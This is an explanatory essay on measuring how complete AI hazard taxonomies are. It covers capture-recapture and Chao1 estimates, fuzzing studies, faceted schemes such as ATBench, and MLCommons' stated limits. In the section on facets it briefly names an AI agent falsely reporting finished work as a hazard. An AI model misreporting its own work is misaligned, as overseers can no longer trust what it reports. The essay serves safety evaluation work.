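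The 50 classes cover about 97% of reports, but the other 3% may account for most of the harm, and neither estimate measures severity. If an incident in an unseen class is on average 100 times as severe as one in a known class, the unseen classes account for 300/(300 + 97), or about three quarters, of the total harm.

The Chao1 estimate also depends on very few reports. If one more report falls in a class seen only once before, f₁ falls to 11, f₂ rises to 7, and the estimated total drops from 62 to 59.

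The same arithmetic can help a builder decide when to stop reading an encyclopedia. If 400 randomly chosen hazardous headings give the same counts, about 3% of the remaining hazardous headings should lead to a new class. This estimate doesn't cover hazards without a heading. The builder also has to take the counts before balancing the test items. In a set with 100 items per category, no category appears only once or twice, so the formulas would give an estimate of zero missing categories.

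Builders who repeatedly ask a language model for hazards need similar care. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies estimators of this kind to the brands and websites a model names in its answers. It distinguishes how much of the observed set the calls recover from how many items remain unseen, and notes that the observed set depends on the number of calls and the system's settings. A model that stops producing new hazards under one set of instructions may still produce more under another.

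### What software testers have learned

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document or program. The first study covered 13 review sessions, and nobody knew the true number of defects. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026), researchers later put 15 to 29 known defects into each of four documents so that they could check the estimates. Hazard researchers can't easily copy this design, because they could only plant hazards they had already thought of.

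Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied unseen-species estimates to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find faults. Each input corresponds to an animal an ecologist catches, and the path the program takes through its code on that input corresponds to the animal's species. Rare paths give the best information about undiscovered paths, just as classes seen once or twice do for unseen classes in Chao1.

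Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months of computing time. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer generated more inputs. This is encouraging because AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, rather than sampling at random.

Fuzzing suits these methods much better than hazard research does. A program records which path each input took, and the samples are very large. Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day when Böhme wrote. A hazard researcher might have 400 incident reports and would have to decide by hand what counts as a class.

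Böhme also uses the estimates to measure the remaining risk when a fuzzer has found no vulnerability, by putting an upper bound on the probability that the fuzzer's next input will expose one. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs the way a fuzzer does, and may look for the rare case the fuzzer missed. The 3% in the example is limited in the same way, because it applies only to further reports from the same source.

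Researchers have also begun to use capture-recapture with language models. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites VSAT, a preprint in which Daishiro Hirashima estimates how complete a security audit of a web application is. Language models audit the application through several "lenses", or ways of examining it, and the findings from each lens serve as a separate list. A taxonomy builder could do something similar by asking a model to look for hazards from the viewpoints of a doctor, a lawyer and a thief.

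A single model used in three roles may have the same blind spots in each. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model reviewed Python functions repeatedly. One reading flagged 10.7% of the defective functions on average. If the readings had been independent and every defect equally easy to find, eight readings together would have flagged about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸), but they flagged only 30%. Twenty readings spread across three model families flagged 48% of the defective functions, but also 36% of the correct ones.

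Using several models can catch some problems that a single model misses. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compares five models' findings with 24 problems that human experts had corrected in a benchmark. The best single model found 13 of them, and the five together found 20. The 24 include only problems the experts found, so the comparison can't show how many problems both the experts and the models missed.

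### A check against a known total

Takamatsu and colleagues compared a capture-recapture estimate with a complete count. They used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was released in November 2026 and fills about 175,000 files written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Volunteers were shortening it by deleting definitions and lemmas that nothing else seemed to use. One of the researchers deleted eight after a text search missed some of their uses, and had to restore six of them three minutes later.

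A compiled version of the proof records which file uses which lemma or definition. In a random sample of 1,000 files, it recorded 74,660 uses of material from other files. A simple text search proposed 14,704 such uses, of which 12,025 were real. With the compiled record as the first list and the text search as the second, capture-recapture gives

74,660 × 14,704/12,025 ≈ 91,300,

or 1.22 times the true number. A more careful search gave 1.14 times.

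This is a weaker test than it seems, as Takamatsu and colleagues point out. Because the first list was already complete, dividing the estimate by the known total cancels that total and leaves 14,704/12,025, the number of proposals the search made divided by the number that were correct. The ratio would have been the same if the search had found half as many real uses and made half as many mistakes. In practice neither list would be complete, and the study doesn't show how well the method works in that case.

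False entries make the estimate too high because they lengthen one team's list without adding to its overlap with the other team's list, unless both teams make the same mistake. A team that draws on an encyclopedia can add many false entries by listing hazards that no AI system could cause.

The 95% interval for the simple search ran from 90,654 to 91,930, well above the true 74,660. Such intervals reflect only sampling uncertainty, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the assumptions hold.

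### Teams that read the same encyclopedia

Some uses in the Lean proof have no name in the source text, so no combination of text searches can find them. Teams that work from an encyclopedia have the same problem with hazards that have no heading.

Suppose AI systems pose 100 hazards and the encyclopedia has headings for 60. Two teams search the headings separately. Team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, as one would expect from independent work. The formula gives an estimated total of 60, which leaves out the 40 hazards missing from the encyclopedia. The teams found 50 hazards between them, so they would report 83% coverage when the true figure is 50%. Comparing published taxonomies that borrow from one another causes a similar underestimate.

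Theodoro measured how badly a shared cause of gaps can distort an estimate. The experiment replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while two logs tracked the agents' actions and a separate ledger kept the true count. In each run, Theodoro simultaneously shut down the components that forwarded the two logs, then restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. An average run had roughly 330 actions, about 56 of which appeared in neither log. Capture-recapture with these two logs accounted for only about two of the 56, and its 95% interval contained the true count in 10 of 277 runs. The intervals were typically less than four actions wide, so the results looked precise.

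Theodoro then compared everything in the two logs with a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run. This record also had gaps, because later actions sometimes undid earlier ones, but the shutdowns did not cause those gaps. The interval now contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly because of timing faults, and counting all of them as failures lowers the result to 269 of 300 runs.

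A taxonomy builder can do something similar by merging the two encyclopedia lists and comparing the result with a source whose gaps have other causes, such as calls to a consumer helpline. If callers describe 20 of the 100 hazards and the teams had found ten of those, the formula gives 51 × 21/11 − 1 ≈ 96, close to the true total.

This works only if the hazards missing from the encyclopedia list are as likely to reach the helpline as the others. Biased salary advice might appear in neither, because people don't know when they have received it. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third record could not show. The interval then contained the true count only 19% of the time, and again nothing in the output revealed the problem.

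Without a suitable third source, a builder can show how the estimate changes when the lists depend on each other:

missing hazards = θ × (found only by A × found only by B)/found by both.

Here θ is an odds ratio: the odds that team B finds a hazard that A found, divided by the odds that it finds one that A missed. If the teams are independent, θ is 1 and the formula gives 20 × 10/20 = 10 missing hazards. If θ is 2, 20 are missing. In the encyclopedia example θ is 5, so 50 are missing. Two lists alone aren't enough to estimate θ. With three lists, a statistician can estimate some of the dependence, but still has to make an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

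Shared reading makes θ larger than 1, so the simple estimate is too low. The estimate of ten missing hazards is therefore a minimum, which is enough to reject a claim of full coverage.

Dividing up the work has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If team A reads the science headings and team B the law headings, their lists will hardly overlap even if together they find nearly everything. Takamatsu and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier study of citations in mathematics textbooks. Authors usually cited a result either by its label or by its name, so a search for labels and a search for names found few of the same citations. Both teams should therefore cover the whole field.

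### Hazards that attract attention

Teams that never share a source can still find the same hazards, because some are much easier to notice than others. Slovic and colleagues report a comparison of how two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, covered deaths in alternate months over a year. The two papers were similar in how much attention they gave each cause of death. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many Americans as homicide did, but the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease.

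The figures also make a good test of capture-recapture, because the researchers looked for a fixed list of causes. Without the totals for all accidents, all cancer and all disease, the list has 37 causes that killed at least one American a year. The Oregon paper reported deaths from 19 of them and the Massachusetts paper from 17, with 14 in common. Chapman's formula gives

20 × 18/15 − 1 = 23.

Together the papers reported 22 of the 37 causes of death, or 59%, although the estimate put their coverage at 96%. Some of the missing causes, such as botulism, were so rare that there may have been no local deaths to report. But neither paper reported a death from breast cancer, which killed about 31,000 Americans a year.

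Some hazards are probably easier to think of than others. Two teams listing hazards are likely to include explosives and suicide, and both may miss a mistranslated pesticide label. The obvious hazards they share make the lists look more complete than they are, so the estimate of missed hazards is too low. Making separate estimates for groups such as crimes, accidents and slow social harms would reduce this error if hazards within a group differ less in how easy they are to think of. But small groups have few shared entries, which makes their estimates unstable.

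Differences in visibility are less of a problem for Chao1, because it is meant to give a minimum. The reports still have to be separate observations. If ten news sites repeat one story about a rare hazard and the builder counts ten reports, a class seen only once will look common, and the estimate of unseen classes will be too low.

### Deciding what counts as one hazard

Someone has to decide which entries on the two lists match, and this decision can change the result more than any choice of formula. Suppose one list has "dangerous cleaning advice" and the other has "wrong information about household chemicals". A lenient judge would call them the same hazard and a strict one would not. The effect on the original example, with lists of 40 and 30, is large:

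| Matches counted | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 | 48 | 94% |
| 20 | 50 | 60 | 84% |
| 15 | 55 | 78 | 70% |

Missing a real match makes the estimate too high, and accepting a false one makes it too low. The rule for what counts as a match can therefore change the result. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, the five models had 20 exact matches out of 24, or 23 when partial matches also counted.

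The size of the categories affects Chao1 in a similar way. If a builder sorts the 400 reports into AILuminate's twelve categories, every category may well contain several reports, so the estimate of missing hazards will be zero. If the builder instead uses the 854 bottom-level labels of the Opir taxonomy, many labels will probably have only one report each, and the estimate will be much higher. Both estimates could be correct for their own categories, so an estimate is meaningful only for a stated level of detail, which the builder should choose before counting.

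Cleaning the data can also change the counts of rare classes. Rowe and colleagues' list of Reddit complaints leaves out the less common descriptions, so applying Chao1 to it would lose most of the evidence about unseen classes. Counting two names for one hazard as separate classes causes the opposite error. If three of the twelve classes seen once are other names for common classes, the correct count is 47 classes, nine of them seen once, and the estimated total falls from 62 to about 54.

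### Hazards that appear after the count

New AI hazards can appear between two lists, just as fish in a lake can breed between two catches. Suppose team A lists hazards in January, companies then release assistants that make phone calls, and team B lists hazards in July. Team A could not have listed the hazards of those calls. If team B notices new hazards as easily as old ones, the estimate is right for July but too high for January.

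A team that relies on an encyclopedia notices new hazards less easily, because many have no heading yet. The July estimate therefore misses some of them and is too low. An estimate based on incident reports can be too high or too low. A hazard class seen once may belong to a model that its maker has since withdrawn, which makes the estimate of unseen hazards too high for today's systems. A hazard that appeared last week has had little chance to be reported, which makes the estimate too low.

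Both teams should therefore work at the same time, and reports should come from a short, stated period. Even a correct estimate goes out of date as new hazards appear.

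## Extending the taxonomy and wording the coverage claim

A builder who knows that at least ten hazards are missing still has to find out which ones. A crosswalk identifies some of the gaps, and the builder can fill those by adding a category. But the builder has to arrange the taxonomy differently to cover failures that can occur under any subject, such as an agent misreporting its own work, because one new category would not be enough.

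### Facets

The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan faced a similar problem. Most classifications listed complete subjects, so a book on an unlisted combination had no proper place. His Colon Classification (1933) instead listed simple concepts that cataloguers could combine. He sorted the concepts into five facets: personality (the main thing a work is about), matter, energy (an action or process), space and time. A cataloguer could build the number for a book on treating tuberculosis in India in the 1950s from those parts, even if nobody had written on the subject before. With ten concepts in each facet, 50 entries allow 100,000 combinations.

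A hazard taxonomy can use the encyclopedia's headings as one facet, the subject. Other facets could be what the system does wrong, who gets hurt, and how long the harm takes to build up. Combining "false report of finished work" with every subject leads the builder to consider such reports about bridges, tax returns and hospital records, even though no heading names those combinations.

For later MLCommons benchmarks, Vidgen and colleagues considered a "faceted taxonomy", in which one test item could belong to several hazard categories. That would help with overlaps, such as a threat that is also racist, but it would not reveal new hazards, because the categories would still come from a single list.

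### ATBench and its 1,120 combinations

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, use three facets to describe how AI agents go wrong. Their benchmark contains 1,000 records of agents using tools to carry out tasks, and 497 of the records are unsafe. It tests whether other models can recognize the unsafe records, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. Each unsafe record has one label for the source of the risk, one for the way the agent failed and one for the harm. With 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms, there are

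8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations.

To produce a record, a program picked a combination and some tools, and a language model planned a task in which that failure would occur. A human tester can use the combinations the same way, and may think of a failure that an encyclopedia is unlikely to have a heading for. For example, the combination of corrupted feedback from a tool, failure to check the tool's output, and harm to health might suggest a hospital agent that receives another patient's blood result from a faulty database and orders the wrong treatment.

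Most of the table is empty. Even if every unsafe record had a different combination, 623 of the 1,120 combinations (56%) would have no record. Some of these make little sense, since it is hard to picture an agent frightening someone by doing a task correctly but wastefully. But people overlook hazards that are hard to picture, so the builder should write down a reason for each combination ruled out and list the other empty ones as untested.

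Writing 100 items for every combination of risk source, failure mode and harm would take 112,000 items. A smaller plan, common in software testing, is to cover every pair of labels instead. This takes at least 140 items, one for each pair of failure mode and harm, and the same items also cover every other pair if the builder varies the risk sources suitably. Writing ten items for each of these 140 combinations makes 1,400, which gives each of the 32 labels at least 100. This plan can still miss a danger that arises only when three particular labels occur together.

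People also disagree about where a record belongs. Three annotators separately labelled 50 unsafe records for Li and colleagues. On average they matched the official label 84.7% of the time for the source, 67.3% for the failure mode and 84.7% for the harm. If these errors are independent, an annotator gets all three labels right for only

0.847 × 0.673 × 0.847 ≈ 48%

of the records. Counting filled combinations is therefore less exact than it looks.

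A missing facet is as hard to notice as a missing heading. ATBench has no facet for who gets hurt, so a test set could fill all 1,120 combinations without including any users with dark skin. Checking the table for empty cells won't reveal this gap, because a facet nobody thought of has no cells. A builder can look for such gaps by taking two cases with identical labels and asking whether one test item would catch both. An item about red, swollen skin could catch a missed infection in a light-skinned user but not in a dark-skinned one, so the taxonomy needs a facet for the person harmed. However, each new facet multiplies the number of combinations, and one with five groups of people would raise it to 5,600.

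### Choosing sources to add

Facets only combine ideas the builder already has. To find new ones, the builder needs sources whose gaps have different causes from the encyclopedia's.

| Added source | Hazards it can supply | Hazards it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | New harms that have no article yet | Harms that nobody notices or reports |
| Affected people and those who help them | Harms to people who publish little | Harms that nobody connects with AI |
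| Analysis of the system's functions | Failures that have not happened yet | Harms that build up across many users |
| An encyclopedia in another language | Dangers particular to a place or culture | Dangers that nobody has published on |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies more than 1,400 incidents. The tracker uses existing taxonomies, including MIT's own, so someone may already have filed a new kind of hazard under an old label. A taxonomy builder should therefore read the incident reports, not just their labels.

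Affected people can describe harms that never become incident reports. The Reddit complaints about lost AI companions are one example, but the farm workers with the mistranslated pesticide label may not use Reddit, so the builder would have to ask them directly. People who treat injuries can also recognize dangers that others miss. Ghosh and colleagues describe a study in which a Stanford psychiatry lab graded chatbots' answers about suicide and self-harm, looking for unacceptable answers that an average annotator might accept.

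Engineers often start from what a system is supposed to do. For each function, they ask what happens if the system fails to act, acts when it shouldn't, acts at the wrong time or stops too soon. For example, an assistant that phones clinics may have to cancel appointments. By asking what happens if it cancels one when it shouldn't, engineers can identify the lost dialysis session as a hazard before any patient misses one.

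This analysis is usually the best choice for a builder with time for only one extra source, because it can find hazards before anyone has been hurt by them or published anything about them. It works less well for a general chatbot, whose functions are too open-ended to list, so talking to affected people is probably better there.

### Adapting the list to a place and a use

A taxonomy built from good sources can still be too general for a particular school or hospital. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that a general list of harms is of little use in a setting until the people who work there remake it. They take "vernacularize" from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who used it for the way communities adopt human rights principles and restate them in their own terms. This differs from translation,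 in which specialists look for local equivalents of existing concepts.

Kennedy and Vargas Campos use education as their example. Schools watch pupils more closely than adults would accept elsewhere, and teachers may share sensitive information with parents. But pupils need a safe place to make mistakes, and teachers keep their authority partly by giving fair grades.

Suppose an AI tutor shows the whole class that one pupil got the same question wrong six times. AILuminate's privacy rule would probably allow this, because the rule protects only information that could undermine someone's physical, digital or financial security. Teachers and pupils writing their own list of hazards might well forbid it.

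Local people can miss hazards too. A school used to watching its pupils may not see excessive monitoring as a hazard, so the builder should still check the local list against a general one. Separate lists also make results hard to compare. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, follows the MLCommons taxonomy partly to stay compatible with other work. A reasonable compromise is to share the broad categories and let local people add or redefine the hazards within them. Kennedy and Vargas Campos note that sectors such as education often lack money and trained staff, so someone else may have to pay for this work.

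MLCommons has tried part of this approach in India. Because its main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture, it asked an Indian organization, Tattle Civic Tech, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts each on hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers. The project adapted the prompts to India but kept the existing categories, so it could not add an Indian hazard that fell outside them.

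### Keeping the taxonomy current

An "other" category becomes useful to testers once it contains real cases. Some can come from annotators marking test answers. Under AILuminate's guidelines, annotators should treat truly ambiguous answers as benign and flag borderline ones for review. A builder could add another option, "dangerous, but no rule covers it", with space for a one-sentence explanation. Complaints and incident reports that fit no named category can also go in the "other" category.

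One named person should read these cases every month, because otherwise they may go unexamined, as some early AIDS cases did. The builder also needs to decide in advance when repeated cases become a named category. Three independent reports of the same failure is a sensible starting threshold, or one report if the failure could kill someone. A hazard reported once every two months on average will take about six months to reach three reports and 20 months to reach ten.

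Every change should get a date and a version number. The standard behind the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) has one document for the hazard taxonomy and scoring guide and another that defines which scores count as violations, so MLCommons can change that threshold without rewriting the taxonomy. Under the rules of the 2024 trial, anyone who published results had to give the version number and label results from withdrawn versions "obsolete". When a builder splits a category, keeping the old one as a parent lets readers compare new results with earlier ones.

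Builders should record known gaps even when they can't fix them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes a register that began with problems that the makers of the 2024 trial had found and that could give people a false sense of safety. The register grew as people found more problems in AILuminate, including some for which nobody had identified a remedy.

### How MLCommons describes its limits

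In 2024, Vidgen and colleagues admitted that the taxonomy "does not provide comprehensive coverage." They named the security of the models themselves as an untested area and published the number of prompts in each category. Hate had 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts (63%), mainly because the templates repeated the same sentences for different groups of people, while suicide and self-harm had 1,810 (4%). They also warned that a good result shows only that the test found no weakness, not that the system is safe.

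Ghosh and colleagues make a bolder claim for the next version, AILuminate, which their abstract calls "the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark". That description is hard to reconcile with their limitations section, where they write that the benchmark doesn't test for environmental impact, bias, inaccurate medical advice or attacks by experts. They add that the team wrote the prompts and guidelines in line with American cultural norms, and that the public had no formal chance to comment.

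The taxonomy includes health advice, so its gap in medical advice is easy to miss. Under the guidelines, annotators check whether such advice comes with a disclaimer but do not judge its accuracy. A chatbot could recommend ten times the correct dose and still pass if it also told the user to consult a doctor. A coverage claim therefore has to include the marking rule as well as the category.

The taxonomy still has twelve categories in 2026. MLCommons says on its website that the benchmark tests only single exchanges and leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, such as bias. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the safety tests now exist in English, French and Chinese, and work on tests for agents is under way. The jailbreak benchmark, which tests resistance to prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, uses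 every category except specialized advice. Listing specific exclusions is more useful than just admitting that the taxonomy is incomplete. For example, a hospital choosing a chatbot can see that it needs a separate test for long conversations.

### Writing the claim

A good coverage statement gives readers enough detail to repeat the work or dispute a particular decision. An overclaiming one might read: "Our taxonomy is built on Wikipedia, the world's largest encyclopedia, and covers all AI risk." Here is a corrected version, with invented figures:

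| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | The taxonomy is for a general chatbot that answers single questions from adults in English. Harm means damage to people, groups, institutions or the environment. |
| Sources | Two teams separately searched four levels below Health, Technology and Society in the English Wikipedia of 1 September 2026, and read 400 incident reports from the first half of that year. |
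| Coverage | The taxonomy matches 6 of the 7 domains in the March 2026 MIT AI Risk Repository at least partly. It matches 9 of the 24 subdomains fully, 7 partly and 8 not at all. It also matches 120 of AIR-Bench's 314 detailed categories (38%). Two people coded the matches separately. |
| Test items and weights | There are 100 items for each of 49 hazards and 12 for biological weapons. The overall score weights the 49 equally. Results for biological weapons appear separately, as a raw count. |
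| Exclusions | Prompts to one chatbot reveal little about the six socioeconomic and environmental subdomains, or about risks from several AI systems interacting. The welfare of AI systems is outside the definition of harm. |
| Unseen hazards | The teams listed 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common, which suggests that they missed at least ten at this level of detail. They used the same sources, so the true number could be much higher. |

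A single unlisted hazard would refute the overclaiming statement but not the corrected one, because the corrected one includes a warning to expect missing hazards. A critic could still show that the corrected statement is wrong by repeating the search or finding a bad match.

Many people will read only the abstract or a press release, so the builder also needs a version short enough to quote: "The taxonomy lists 50 hazards from English Wikipedia and 2026 incident reports, at least partly matches 16 of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains, and probably misses ten or more hazards."
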